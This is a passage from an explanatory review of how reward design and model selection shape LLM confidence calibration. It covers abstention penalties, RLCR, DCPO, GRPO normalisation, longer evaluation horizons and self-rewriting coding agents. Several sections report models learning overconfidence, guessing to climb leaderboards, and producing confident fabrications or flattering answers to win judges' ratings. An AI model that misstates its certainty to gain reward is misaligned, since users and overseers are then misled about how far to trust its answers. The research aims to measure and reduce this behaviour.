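Most newer studies report expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model assigns 90% confidence to ten answers and gets six right, and assigns 50% to ten others and gets five right, its ECE is 0.15.

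Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not show. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A model that always states the same confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, even if that confidence matches its accuracy.

### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

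A right-or-wrong reward makes guessing at least as good as saying "I don't know", and it ignores stated confidence. To make abstaining worthwhile, a designer can subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer while still giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. If the model's answer has probability p of being right:

expected reward for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). If the designer wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, the penalty should therefore be:

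L = t / (1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving abstentions a credit equal to the threshold, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

Developers can train models with a penalty for wrong answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the TruthRL method uses a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. But each penalty teaches only one confidence threshold for answering. A model trained with a penalty of 1 should answer when it is 60% likely to be right, which may suit a quiz but not a question about the load limit of a lift. Changing the threshold generally means retraining or choosing a different model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer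 In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

A penalty for wrong answers can also interfere with learning. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and the penalty is 3. Each attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so training pushes the model to abstain. It then has fewer chances to learn to solve the problem, much as an unlucky learner stops trying a good option. Damani and colleagues raise this concern about abstention rewards.

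### Leaderboards reward guessing too

Right-or-wrong scoring has the same effect when developers choose between finished models. Kalai and colleagues (2025) imagine a Model A that signals its uncertainty correctly and a Model B that is similar but always guesses when unsure. Suppose a test has 100 questions and both models know the answers to 60. On the other 40, A abstains and B guesses, getting 8 right, so B scores 68 and A scores 60.

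| Penalty for a wrong answer | Worth answering above | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −28 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −220 |

Without a penalty for errors, B ranks higher than A, even though B makes 32 errors and A makes none. Selection can also undo the effects of training. If a developer trains a model to abstain when unsure but then picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, checkpoints that learned to abstain are at a disadvantage.

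On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench, that grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

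Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the question didn't mention scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

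Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models therefore acted overconfidently, whatever confidence they might have stated. The experiment can't show how much of this came from reward training, because it compared finished products that had been through every stage of development.

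### What a right-or-wrong reward does to confidence

Experiments that test the same model before and after training are more informative. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They repeated the experiment with other models. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and measured both kinds of confidence. The table shows the effect of ordinary training with a right-or-wrong reward.

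| Study and model | Measure | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B | Stated | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B | Stated | Six other tests | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani, Qwen3-8B | Stated | HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 |
| Damani, Qwen3-8B | Stated | Other tests | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Ma, Qwen3-8B | Stated | Five maths tests | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 |
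| Ma, Qwen3-8B | Sequence probability | Five maths tests | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 |

Training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by more than ten points, and increased it slightly on the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). On that assumption, the model's average stated confidence rose from about 93% to about 100% on both HotpotQA and the other tests.

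The results for other models also depend on accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B in the same way, calibration error fell in nine of ten comparisons, all on mathematics tests. Damani and colleagues found that OLMo-2-7B's calibration error didn't change on tests unlike its training. These results don't support a general rule that reward training increases ECE.

After reward training, the models' confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right, even where the average gap between confidence and accuracy had narrowed. AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, it fell from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence and from 0.796 to 0.749 for sequence probability. ECE can be low despite this loss. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the trained Qwen2.5-7B was consistently 85–100% confident, which happened to be close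 to its accuracy of about 90%.

Ma and colleagues put more weight on a measure that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. After training, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for sequence probability but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. The reported values are hard to interpret because the measure, as the paper defines it, can't be larger than ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the same model's ECE of 0.248.

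Training could raise a model's confidence even if the reward doesn't depend on it. For confidence measured as sequence probability, Ma and colleagues show that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof also shows that any mixture of correct responses earns just as much, so the reward allows this concentration without requiring it. The ordinary policy gradient could cause it, since it tends to widen an initial lead between equally rewarded options.

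Stated confidence is harder to explain. Damani and colleagues never asked the model for a confidence score when they trained it with the right-or-wrong reward, so the near-certainty it expressed in testing was a side effect. Other studies they cite have mixed results. Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can express their confidence better. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that training for reasoning often makes models worse at abstaining.

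### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), makes the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model cannot do well by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero, as the expected reward shows.

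1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected Brier penalty, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², is smallest when the model honestly states q = p.
2. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the model receives the most reward on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting the probability that it is right. An answer that is certain to be wrong receives 0, and one with a 50% chance of being right receives 0.25 on average.

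The reward can also be read as a series of bets. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that adding up Kalai and colleagues' penalties over many thresholds gives rewards that favour both accuracy and honesty. RLCR is one such sum. Suppose a model that states 80% confidence must buy a ticket at every price from 0 to 0.80, and each ticket pays 1 if the answer is right. With the stakes doubled, the model gains 0.96 if it is right and loses 0.64 if it is wrong, as it does under RLCR. As with the delivery robot, a wide range of bets means that any error in the probability lowers the expected reward.

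On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.03 after RLCR, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 62.1% rather than 63.0%. On the six other tests, its error was 0.21 rather than 0.46, and its accuracy was 56.2% rather than 53.9%. Calibration improved less for Qwen3-8B, whose error on HotpotQA fell to 0.23.

Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the researchers asked the ordinarily trained model to do this, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. An RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an error of only 0.09.

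To correct the ordinarily trained model's near-certainty, Damani and colleagues also trained a second network to predict whether that model's answers were right. This reduced the calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA, but the error was still 0.24 on the other tests, and the approach requires running two large models.

RLCR did not make confidence fully coherent. On tests unlike its training, the model could give high confidence to several answers to the same question when only one could be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method so that the model lists several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. When only one answer can be right, the confidences must add up to no more than 1. In a test of medical diagnosis, three listed answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 from three separate RLCR responses.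 But the first listed answer was right less often than RLCR's, at 43% compared with 55%.

### When the penalty is too strong

RLCR works because the Brier penalty is never larger than the reward for being right. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and with it the honest expected reward becomes:

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, which is more than an answer with an even chance of being right. A genuine attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. Doubling the Brier penalty creates a similar problem below 50%.

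Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a small prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier penalty, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it almost always gave the invalid answer, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. This did not happen on HotpotQA, where accuracy with the logarithmic penalty was 59.5%.

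Tan and colleagues then found the problem in ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two paragraphs at random. The table gives accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
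| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up where its chances were lowest. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Someone who wants a model to abstain below 50% might welcome that, and Tan and colleagues leave open which behaviour is better when information is missing.

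But training can overshoot the intended threshold. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. A model trained on correctness alone solved 53% of the easy problems, so it must have had a more than 50% chance of solving some of the problems that the other model gave up on.

A small enough weight on the logarithmic penalty prevents this, as long as stated confidence can't get too close to zero. But when Tan and colleagues rewarded calibration without rewarding correctness, accuracy was close to zero on all their datasets.

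Rewards that favour both accuracy and honesty can still differ in which errors they penalise more. Tan and colleagues compared several such rewards on three small models. Rewarding correctness alone made the models most overconfident, and they became less so as the penalty for overconfidence increased. One exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where badly formatted answers distorted the results. Accuracy was mostly similar across these rewards, but the one that penalised overconfidence most heavily reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%.

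### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together causes a conflict. They prove that, for an overconfident model, an update that raises accuracy partly opposes an update that improves calibration. They assume that correct responses carry higher confidence than wrong ones, and define the model's confidence on a question as the average confidence of the responses it might give. Making correct responses more common then raises this average, which is already too high.

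Suppose a model gives a right answer with 95% confidence half the time and a wrong answer with 85% confidence the other half. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 50%. If training makes it give the right answer 60% of the time, its average confidence rises to 91%, which is the conflict in the proof. But the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows from 40 points to 31.

The proof doesn't account for this improvement because it holds the accuracy target fixed when calculating how an update affects calibration. The target is the model's own accuracy, so an update can change it. Including that change in the calculation can remove the conflict, as it does in this example.

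Damani and colleagues' theorem describes the best possible policy, assuming the model can attach any confidence to any answer. Ma and colleagues instead describe the direction of a single update to a model whose confidence is tied to its responses. Even if the updates did conflict, the best policy could still be both accurate and calibrated, though a limited network might have trouble reaching it.

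Ma and colleagues' solution, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), separates the two updates. The model writes its answer and then its confidence. The reward for correctness affects only the words of the answer, and the reward for calibration affects only the words that state the confidence. The next table gives Qwen3-8B's averages over the five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
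|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward, no confidence requested in testing | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, confidence requested in testing | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The first row measures sequence probability and the others measure stated confidence. RLCR was 3.9 points less accurate than the ordinary model in the first row, but only 0.9 points less accurate than the ordinary model that also had to state its confidence. Much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from having to state a confidence. DCPO avoided the loss, which is good evidence that separating the updates helps, whether or not the proof explains why.

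DCPO's reward for confidence is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues note, and it can favour overconfidence. It penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, which is halfway between the accuracy of the whole group of answers and the correctness of the individual answer. Suppose 70% of the answers to a question are right and the model can't tell which. The target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Stating 85% gives an average penalty of 0.15, while stating the true rate of 70% gives 0.21. DCPO nevertheless had the lowest calibration error in the table.

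### Judges who prefer confident answers

For tasks without a single correct answer, developers use human or model judges, which may reward confidence where an automatic checker would ignore it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that if a reward model favours confident, detailed answers over accurate ones, training shifts the policy towards elaborate fabrications.

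Such a preference is worse than indifference. Suppose a judge gives 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus of b times the stated confidence. The best policy then always states 100%, however unlikely its answer is to be right. Adding a Brier penalty helps but doesn't fully correct the bias. The terms that depend on the stated confidence q are now bq − (q − p)², which is greatest when:

q = p + b/2

With a bonus of 0.2, a model with a 70% chance of being right would get the highest reward by stating 80%. Collecting more judgments from people who share the preference would only reinforce it.

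Damani and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025) as evidence that reward training can make even initially well-calibrated models overconfident. To counter this, Leng and colleagues included stated confidence scores when training the reward model. Other evidence is more favourable to RLHF. According to Damani and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the stated confidence of RLHF-trained models was better calibrated than their probabilities. This comparison helps in choosing which measure to trust after training, but it doesn't show whether training improved calibration. Kalai and colleagues (2025) also note that RLHF has reduced some false statements, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

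### Forecasting models trained on outcomes

A forecasting model mainly outputs probabilities, such as the chance that a candidate will win an election. Once the outcome is known, developers can reward the forecast directly with a proper scoring rule, so they can train on past questions without waiting for new outcomes. In ordinary question answering, a model rewarded only for calibration can score well by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting no confidence in it. A forecasting question fixes the event in advance, so the model cannot do this and no separate reward for correctness is needed.

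The training algorithm can still undo the benefit of a good scoring rule. GRPO often divides each answer's advantage over its group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model produces two forecasts, 60% and 90%. The 60% forecast is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score.

| Outcome | Chance | Better forecast | Margin in Brier score | Advantage after division |
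|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | 90% | 0.15 | +1 for 90%, −1 for 60% |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | 60% | 0.45 | +1 for 60%, −1 for 90% |

On average, the 60% forecast scores better by 0.3 × 0.45 − 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.03. But the division turns every win into +1, whatever the margin, so training favours the forecast that wins more often, which is the overconfident one. Training on more questions would not fix this, because the error is in how the algorithm weighs each result. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) report in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO induces overconfidence when outcomes are random.

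Removing the division restores the correct preference in this example. Damani and colleagues removed it when training with RLCR, following work on forecasting by Turtel and colleagues (2025), and suggested that this might help with extreme miscalibration. Tan and colleagues also trained without it.

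## Does judging policies over a longer period solve the problem?

Judging policies over a longer period helps when a poor policy wins by luck or because its harmful effects appear late. It can't correct for a reward that ignores confidence, such as the right-or-wrong scores in the last section. If policies are still learning, their current scores may also be a poor guide to their later ones.

Suppose policy A scores 50 today and gains 1 point a week until it reaches 60. Policy B scores 40 and gains 2 points a week until it reaches 80. A developer who compares them after five weeks finds A ahead by 55 to 50, and repeating the five-week test would give the same result. If the developer keeps B, it draws level in week 10 and eventually leads by 20 points.

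Judging policies on a longer record is different from waiting longer to judge them, because the record still includes the early weeks when A scored higher. If the developer ranked the policies by the average of all their weekly scores so far, A would stay ahead until week 17, seven weeks after B's weekly score had caught up.

### Selecting firms that are still learning

*Myopia of Selection* (Levinthal and Posen, 2007) simulates this problem with firms that improve by trial and error. Each firm makes 20 yes-or-no choices, ten in each of two departments, such as research and marketing. The payoff from a choice depends on that choice, five others in the same department and about two in the other department. The simulation draws a random payoff between 0 and 1 for every combination of these choices, and a firm's performance is the average payoff over its 20 choices.

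A firm tries two changes per period for 100 periods, altering one choice at a time. Because the choices interact, it can get stuck at a combination that no single change would improve, even though better combinations exist. The table shows four ways of searching. The last column gives the share of survivors that were selected wrongly under strong selection, as explained below.

| Strategy | How a firm searches | Wrong survivors |
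|---|---|---|
| Blind | Makes a change and reverses it in the next period if performance fell | 71% |
| Integrated | Checks each change first and makes it only if the whole firm gains | 65% |
| Parallel | Each department checks and makes changes for its own benefit | 66% |
| Sequential | Like parallel, but only the first department searches until period 30 | 77% |

When every firm survived, all four strategies reached the same average performance, about 0.69. Levinthal and Posen then eliminated firms during the search. In each period, a firm's chance of survival was the ratio of its performance to the best firm's, raised to a power that set the strength of selection. Strong selection eliminated about 95% of firms by period 100, and weak selection about half.

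A survivor counted as an error if it would not have ranked in the top n firms in period 100 had no firms been eliminated, where n is the number of survivors. With about ten survivors out of 200, an error rate of 71% means that about seven of the true top ten had been eliminated. Eliminating firms at random would give an error rate of 95%, so selecting on current performance did better than chance but still eliminated most of the best firms.

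Sequential firms did worst because their early results were the most misleading. They improved quickly in one department, but once the second department started making changes, much of what the first had learned no longer applied. The correlation between performance in period 15 and period 100 was 0.27 for sequential firms, 0.36 for blind firms and 0.52 for integrated firms.

Selection therefore favoured strategies whose early results predicted their later ones. When integrated and blind firms started in equal numbers, integrated firms made up 63% of the survivors under strong selection, and an integrated firm was the top performer nearly 80% of the time. Sequential firms lost to blind ones. But the effect on average performance was small. When each strategy was simulated separately, surviving integrated firms scored 0.0047 higher than surviving blind firms.

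Levinthal and Posen also argue that weak selection makes fewer mistakes, since its error rate for blind firms was 39% rather than 71%. But most of that difference comes from keeping more firms. When half the firms survive, even random elimination would be wrong only about 49% of the time.

Two further experiments test delayed selection and the use of past performance separately. Selecting only once, in period 15, raised the error rates by 7% to 15% under strong selection, though Levinthal and Posen expect a later cut-off to do better. Adding twenty periods of past performance to the selection rule lowered the error rate by 1.2% for blind firms but raised it by 4% to 9% for the others. Past results help to correct for a bad period in blind firms, which often try bad changes. The latest result is the best guide for integrated firms because they never get worse.

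These results come from a stable environment with no new entrants, where firms never change how they search. If the environment kept changing, a result from period 100 might be out of date by the time anyone used it.

### Learning rates that fall too early

Developers of neural networks face the same problem when they tune the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a network's weights. Lowering the rate usually improves the score immediately, because the weights stop jumping around a good setting, but it also slows further progress.

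Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) analysed this in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* using a noisy quadratic cost function. In a small example of this kind, the error is ½(x² + 0.01y²). Training uses a slope for x with noise of standard deviation 1, and an exact slope for y. At the start, x is already fluctuating around its best value of 0, while y is at 10 and must fall to 0. The table compares two learning rates.

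| Steps | Error if the rate stays at 0.5 | Error if the rate drops to 0.05 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Someone who judged the two rates after ten steps would choose the lower one. But the best plan is to keep the high rate while y is still moving, then lower it to reduce the noise in x. Lowering the rate after 900 steps gives an error of about 0.01 at step 1,000.

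Automatic tuning methods have to repeat a training process thousands of times, so they usually evaluate each setting over a much shorter period than a real training run. Wu and colleagues called the resulting bias "short-horizon bias". On standard datasets, tuning with a horizon of 100 steps still produced learning rates several orders of magnitude too small.

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) addressed the same bias in population-based training. In its image-recognition experiments, 50 networks trained at once. Every 2,400 steps, each network scoring in the bottom quarter copied one in the top quarter and randomly changed its learning rate. Networks that had just lowered their learning rates scored best, so low rates spread early.

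The proposed alternative, FIRE PBT, splits the population into groups. One group still competes on current score. The others compete on how quickly their networks improve when trained further with the next group's settings. The method assumes that if two networks have similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. In the opening example, at a score of 55, A gains 1 point a week and B gains 2, so this rule would correctly prefer B. It would wrongly prefer a policy that gained 3 points a week at that score but stopped improving at 58.

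To compare the methods, Dalibard and Jaderberg trained new networks with the learning-rate schedules each method had found. The average test accuracy was 71.7% for ordinary population-based training, 76.5% for FIRE PBT and 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand. FIRE PBT reached 76.0% even with 22 networks instead of 50. It also learned faster and reached higher rewards on two simulated walking tasks. But judging networks over a longer period used computing power. In the largest image experiment, 18 of the 50 networks were test runs that measured how fast the others could improve.

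### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Similar choices arise when a coding agent modifies itself. The agent is a language model with software that lets it edit and run programs, and it produces new versions of itself by changing that software. A version that scores well may have little room for improvement, while a weaker one may contain a tool that later versions can build on.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive of every version of an agent that could still edit code. Their system picked parents from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring but giving every version some chance. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a SWE-bench Verified subset, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language models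 stayed the same.

The best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Chance may explain some of the decline, because a score of 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, and it performed worse on both benchmarks. That version always modified the latest working agent, even when an earlier one was better, so one bad change could hold back every later agent. The comparison is good evidence that being able to return to earlier agents helps, but it doesn't show how much the archive improves on a rule that always modifies the best agent so far.

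Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well an agent's benchmark score predicted the best average score among its descendants, excluding the agent itself. They compared a measure based on the agent's whole lineage with the scores used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and by the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which climbs towards higher benchmark scores without an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The correlations in the table give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

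| Predictor of descendants' success | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, in SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Benchmark score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Results of the whole lineage | 0.778 | 0.626 |

Squaring these correlations shows that an agent's own score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its descendants' success. The lineage measure pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent takes 60 tests. Agent X passes 30 and its two offspring pass 20 and 22, while agent Y passes 24 and its two offspring pass 33 and 36. X has the better score, but Y's lineage has passed 52% of its tests and X's only 40%, so Wang and colleagues' system would usually modify Y next.

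The correlations exclude the branch containing the best descendant, since including it would have made the prediction partly circular. The lineage measure's advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller when every prediction counted equally, with a correlation of 0.512 compared with 0.444 and 0.406 for the other two. Each correlation also comes from a different collection of agents, because each method built its own. Pooling results across a lineage averages out luck as well as revealing potential, so noisy tests partly explain the weak correlations for single agents.

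The Huxley-Gödel Machine produced a slightly better final agent than its rivals. Its agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent (53.3%) and four more than SICA's (50.0%). SICA also stopped making changes early because of repeated errors. The saving in computing time was clearer, at 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, although part of the saving came from running tests and modifications in parallel.

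A new agent has no descendants, so at first the lineage measure can use only the agent's own results. Later systems are designed to get more information from each test. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares different agents' attempts at the same task to identify useful traits that later versions could inherit. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent that gives extra feedback before the full evaluation.

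### Waiting for the consequences of advice

People usually rate a chatbot's advice before acting on it. Suppose a customer asks whether a laptop has a particular port, and the chatbot's only relevant information is that 40% of similar laptops have one. If the chatbot confidently says yes, the customer immediately rates the answer 0.9 out of 1. If it says it isn't sure and suggests checking the specification, the customer rates the answer 0.7.

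Now suppose the customer rates the answer after the laptop arrives. The confident answer gets 1 if the port is there and 0 if it isn't, an average of 0.4. The honest answer leads the customer to buy a suitable laptop and gets 0.9, so it now ranks above the confident one.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes training language models on ratings of this second kind without the wait, by showing evaluators a simulation of what happens after the advice. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this made the advice significantly more useful than training on immediate ratings did, while users remained highly satisfied. Some evidence suggests that the improvement also carried over to other tasks. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of more complicated decisions.

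Rating answers in hindsight still does not reward calibration directly. If 95% of similar laptops had the port, the confident answer would average 0.95 and score higher than the honest one, even if the assistant claimed to be certain. Later ratings penalise overconfidence only when it leads to bad results often enough.

### What a longer horizon costs

With a fixed budget, longer trials mean fewer trials. A developer with 1,000 days of simulated time could run a warehouse robot for one day in each of 1,000 warehouses, or for 100 days in each of ten. If the robot's average daily reward varies between warehouses with a standard deviation of 1, this variation alone gives a standard error of 0.03 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. The longer trials would reveal a breakdown on day 60, but they would be far worse at distinguishing a good robot from one that happened to get easy warehouses.

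Judging policies over a longer period also makes it harder to tell which action earned the reward. Suppose one action immediately earns 1 more than another, and the reward at every step has independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. If training uses only the immediate reward, about eight tries of each action are enough to make the difference in average reward twice its standard error. If training credits the action with the total reward over 100 steps, the standard deviation rises to 10, and the same precision takes about 800 tries of each action, with each try lasting 100 times as long.

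Waiting longer to choose a policy can improve the choice but delays its benefits. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, where an agent that adopts a change early may be relying on incomplete evidence, while one that waits can test the change more broadly. They recommend comparing the updated agent with an unchanged copy on new tasks, because success on the task that prompted a change doesn't show that the change will help again.

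A policy can predict later consequences instead of waiting for them, but then errors in its model matter more. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that a planner with an inaccurate model can do better by planning less far ahead.

For example, suppose a robot can collect a nearby parcel worth 1 or try to reach a distant one. To reach the distant parcel, it must succeed at five steps in a row, each with a true chance of 80%, so it gets there 33% of the time. The distant parcel is worth 2 on half of all days and 3.5 on the other half.

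- A robot that plans one step ahead always takes the nearby parcel and earns 1.00 on average.
- A robot that plans five steps ahead with an accurate model goes for the distant parcel only when it is worth 3.5, and earns 1.07.
- A robot that plans five steps ahead but thinks each step has a 90% chance of success always goes for the distant parcel, and earns 0.90.

The error of 10 percentage points per step grows to 26 points over five steps. Planning further ahead also means comparing more plans, which brings back the winner's curse. With two possible actions per step, there are two plans for one step and 1,024 for ten steps. If all the plans were equally good and the model's errors about them were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the model would overrate its top-scoring plan by about 0.06 with two plans and 0.32 with 1,024. Real plans share steps, so their errors are correlated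 and the effect is smaller.

### Which problems a longer horizon fixes

The next table lists the ways a poor policy can win, grouped by what happens to each when reward is counted over a longer period and the tasks stay the same.

| How a poor policy wins | Effect of a longer horizon | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Its costs arrive late | Removes | The horizon must reach the costs |
| Exploring earns nothing at first | Removes | Training must credit exploration with the later gains, and enough rounds must remain |
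| Luck changes between rounds | Reduces | Good and bad luck average out, or compounding losses catch up |
| Better policies are still learning | Reduces | Later scores are closer to final ones |
| It generalises too widely | Reduces | More careful learners have time to catch up |
| Its luck lasts | Leaves | Every round repeats the same luck |
| No decision tests its beliefs | Leaves | Only new tasks or stakes would expose the error |
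| It has stopped trying a better option | Leaves | It must try the option again |
| Its bias offsets noisy choices or unequal costs of error | Leaves | The bias raises average reward |
| Its bias changes what rivals do | Depends | Watching for longer doesn't help, but crediting actions with rivals' responses could |
| The reward ignores confidence | Leaves | More rounds repeat the same incentive |

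Exploration and abandoned options are in different rows because a longer horizon gives a learner a reason to try an option only if the learner thinks the option might be good.

Outside a controlled test, a longer period usually brings new tasks, which may expose errors such as the delivery robot's mistaken belief about the door. But a developer could introduce those tasks on the first day.
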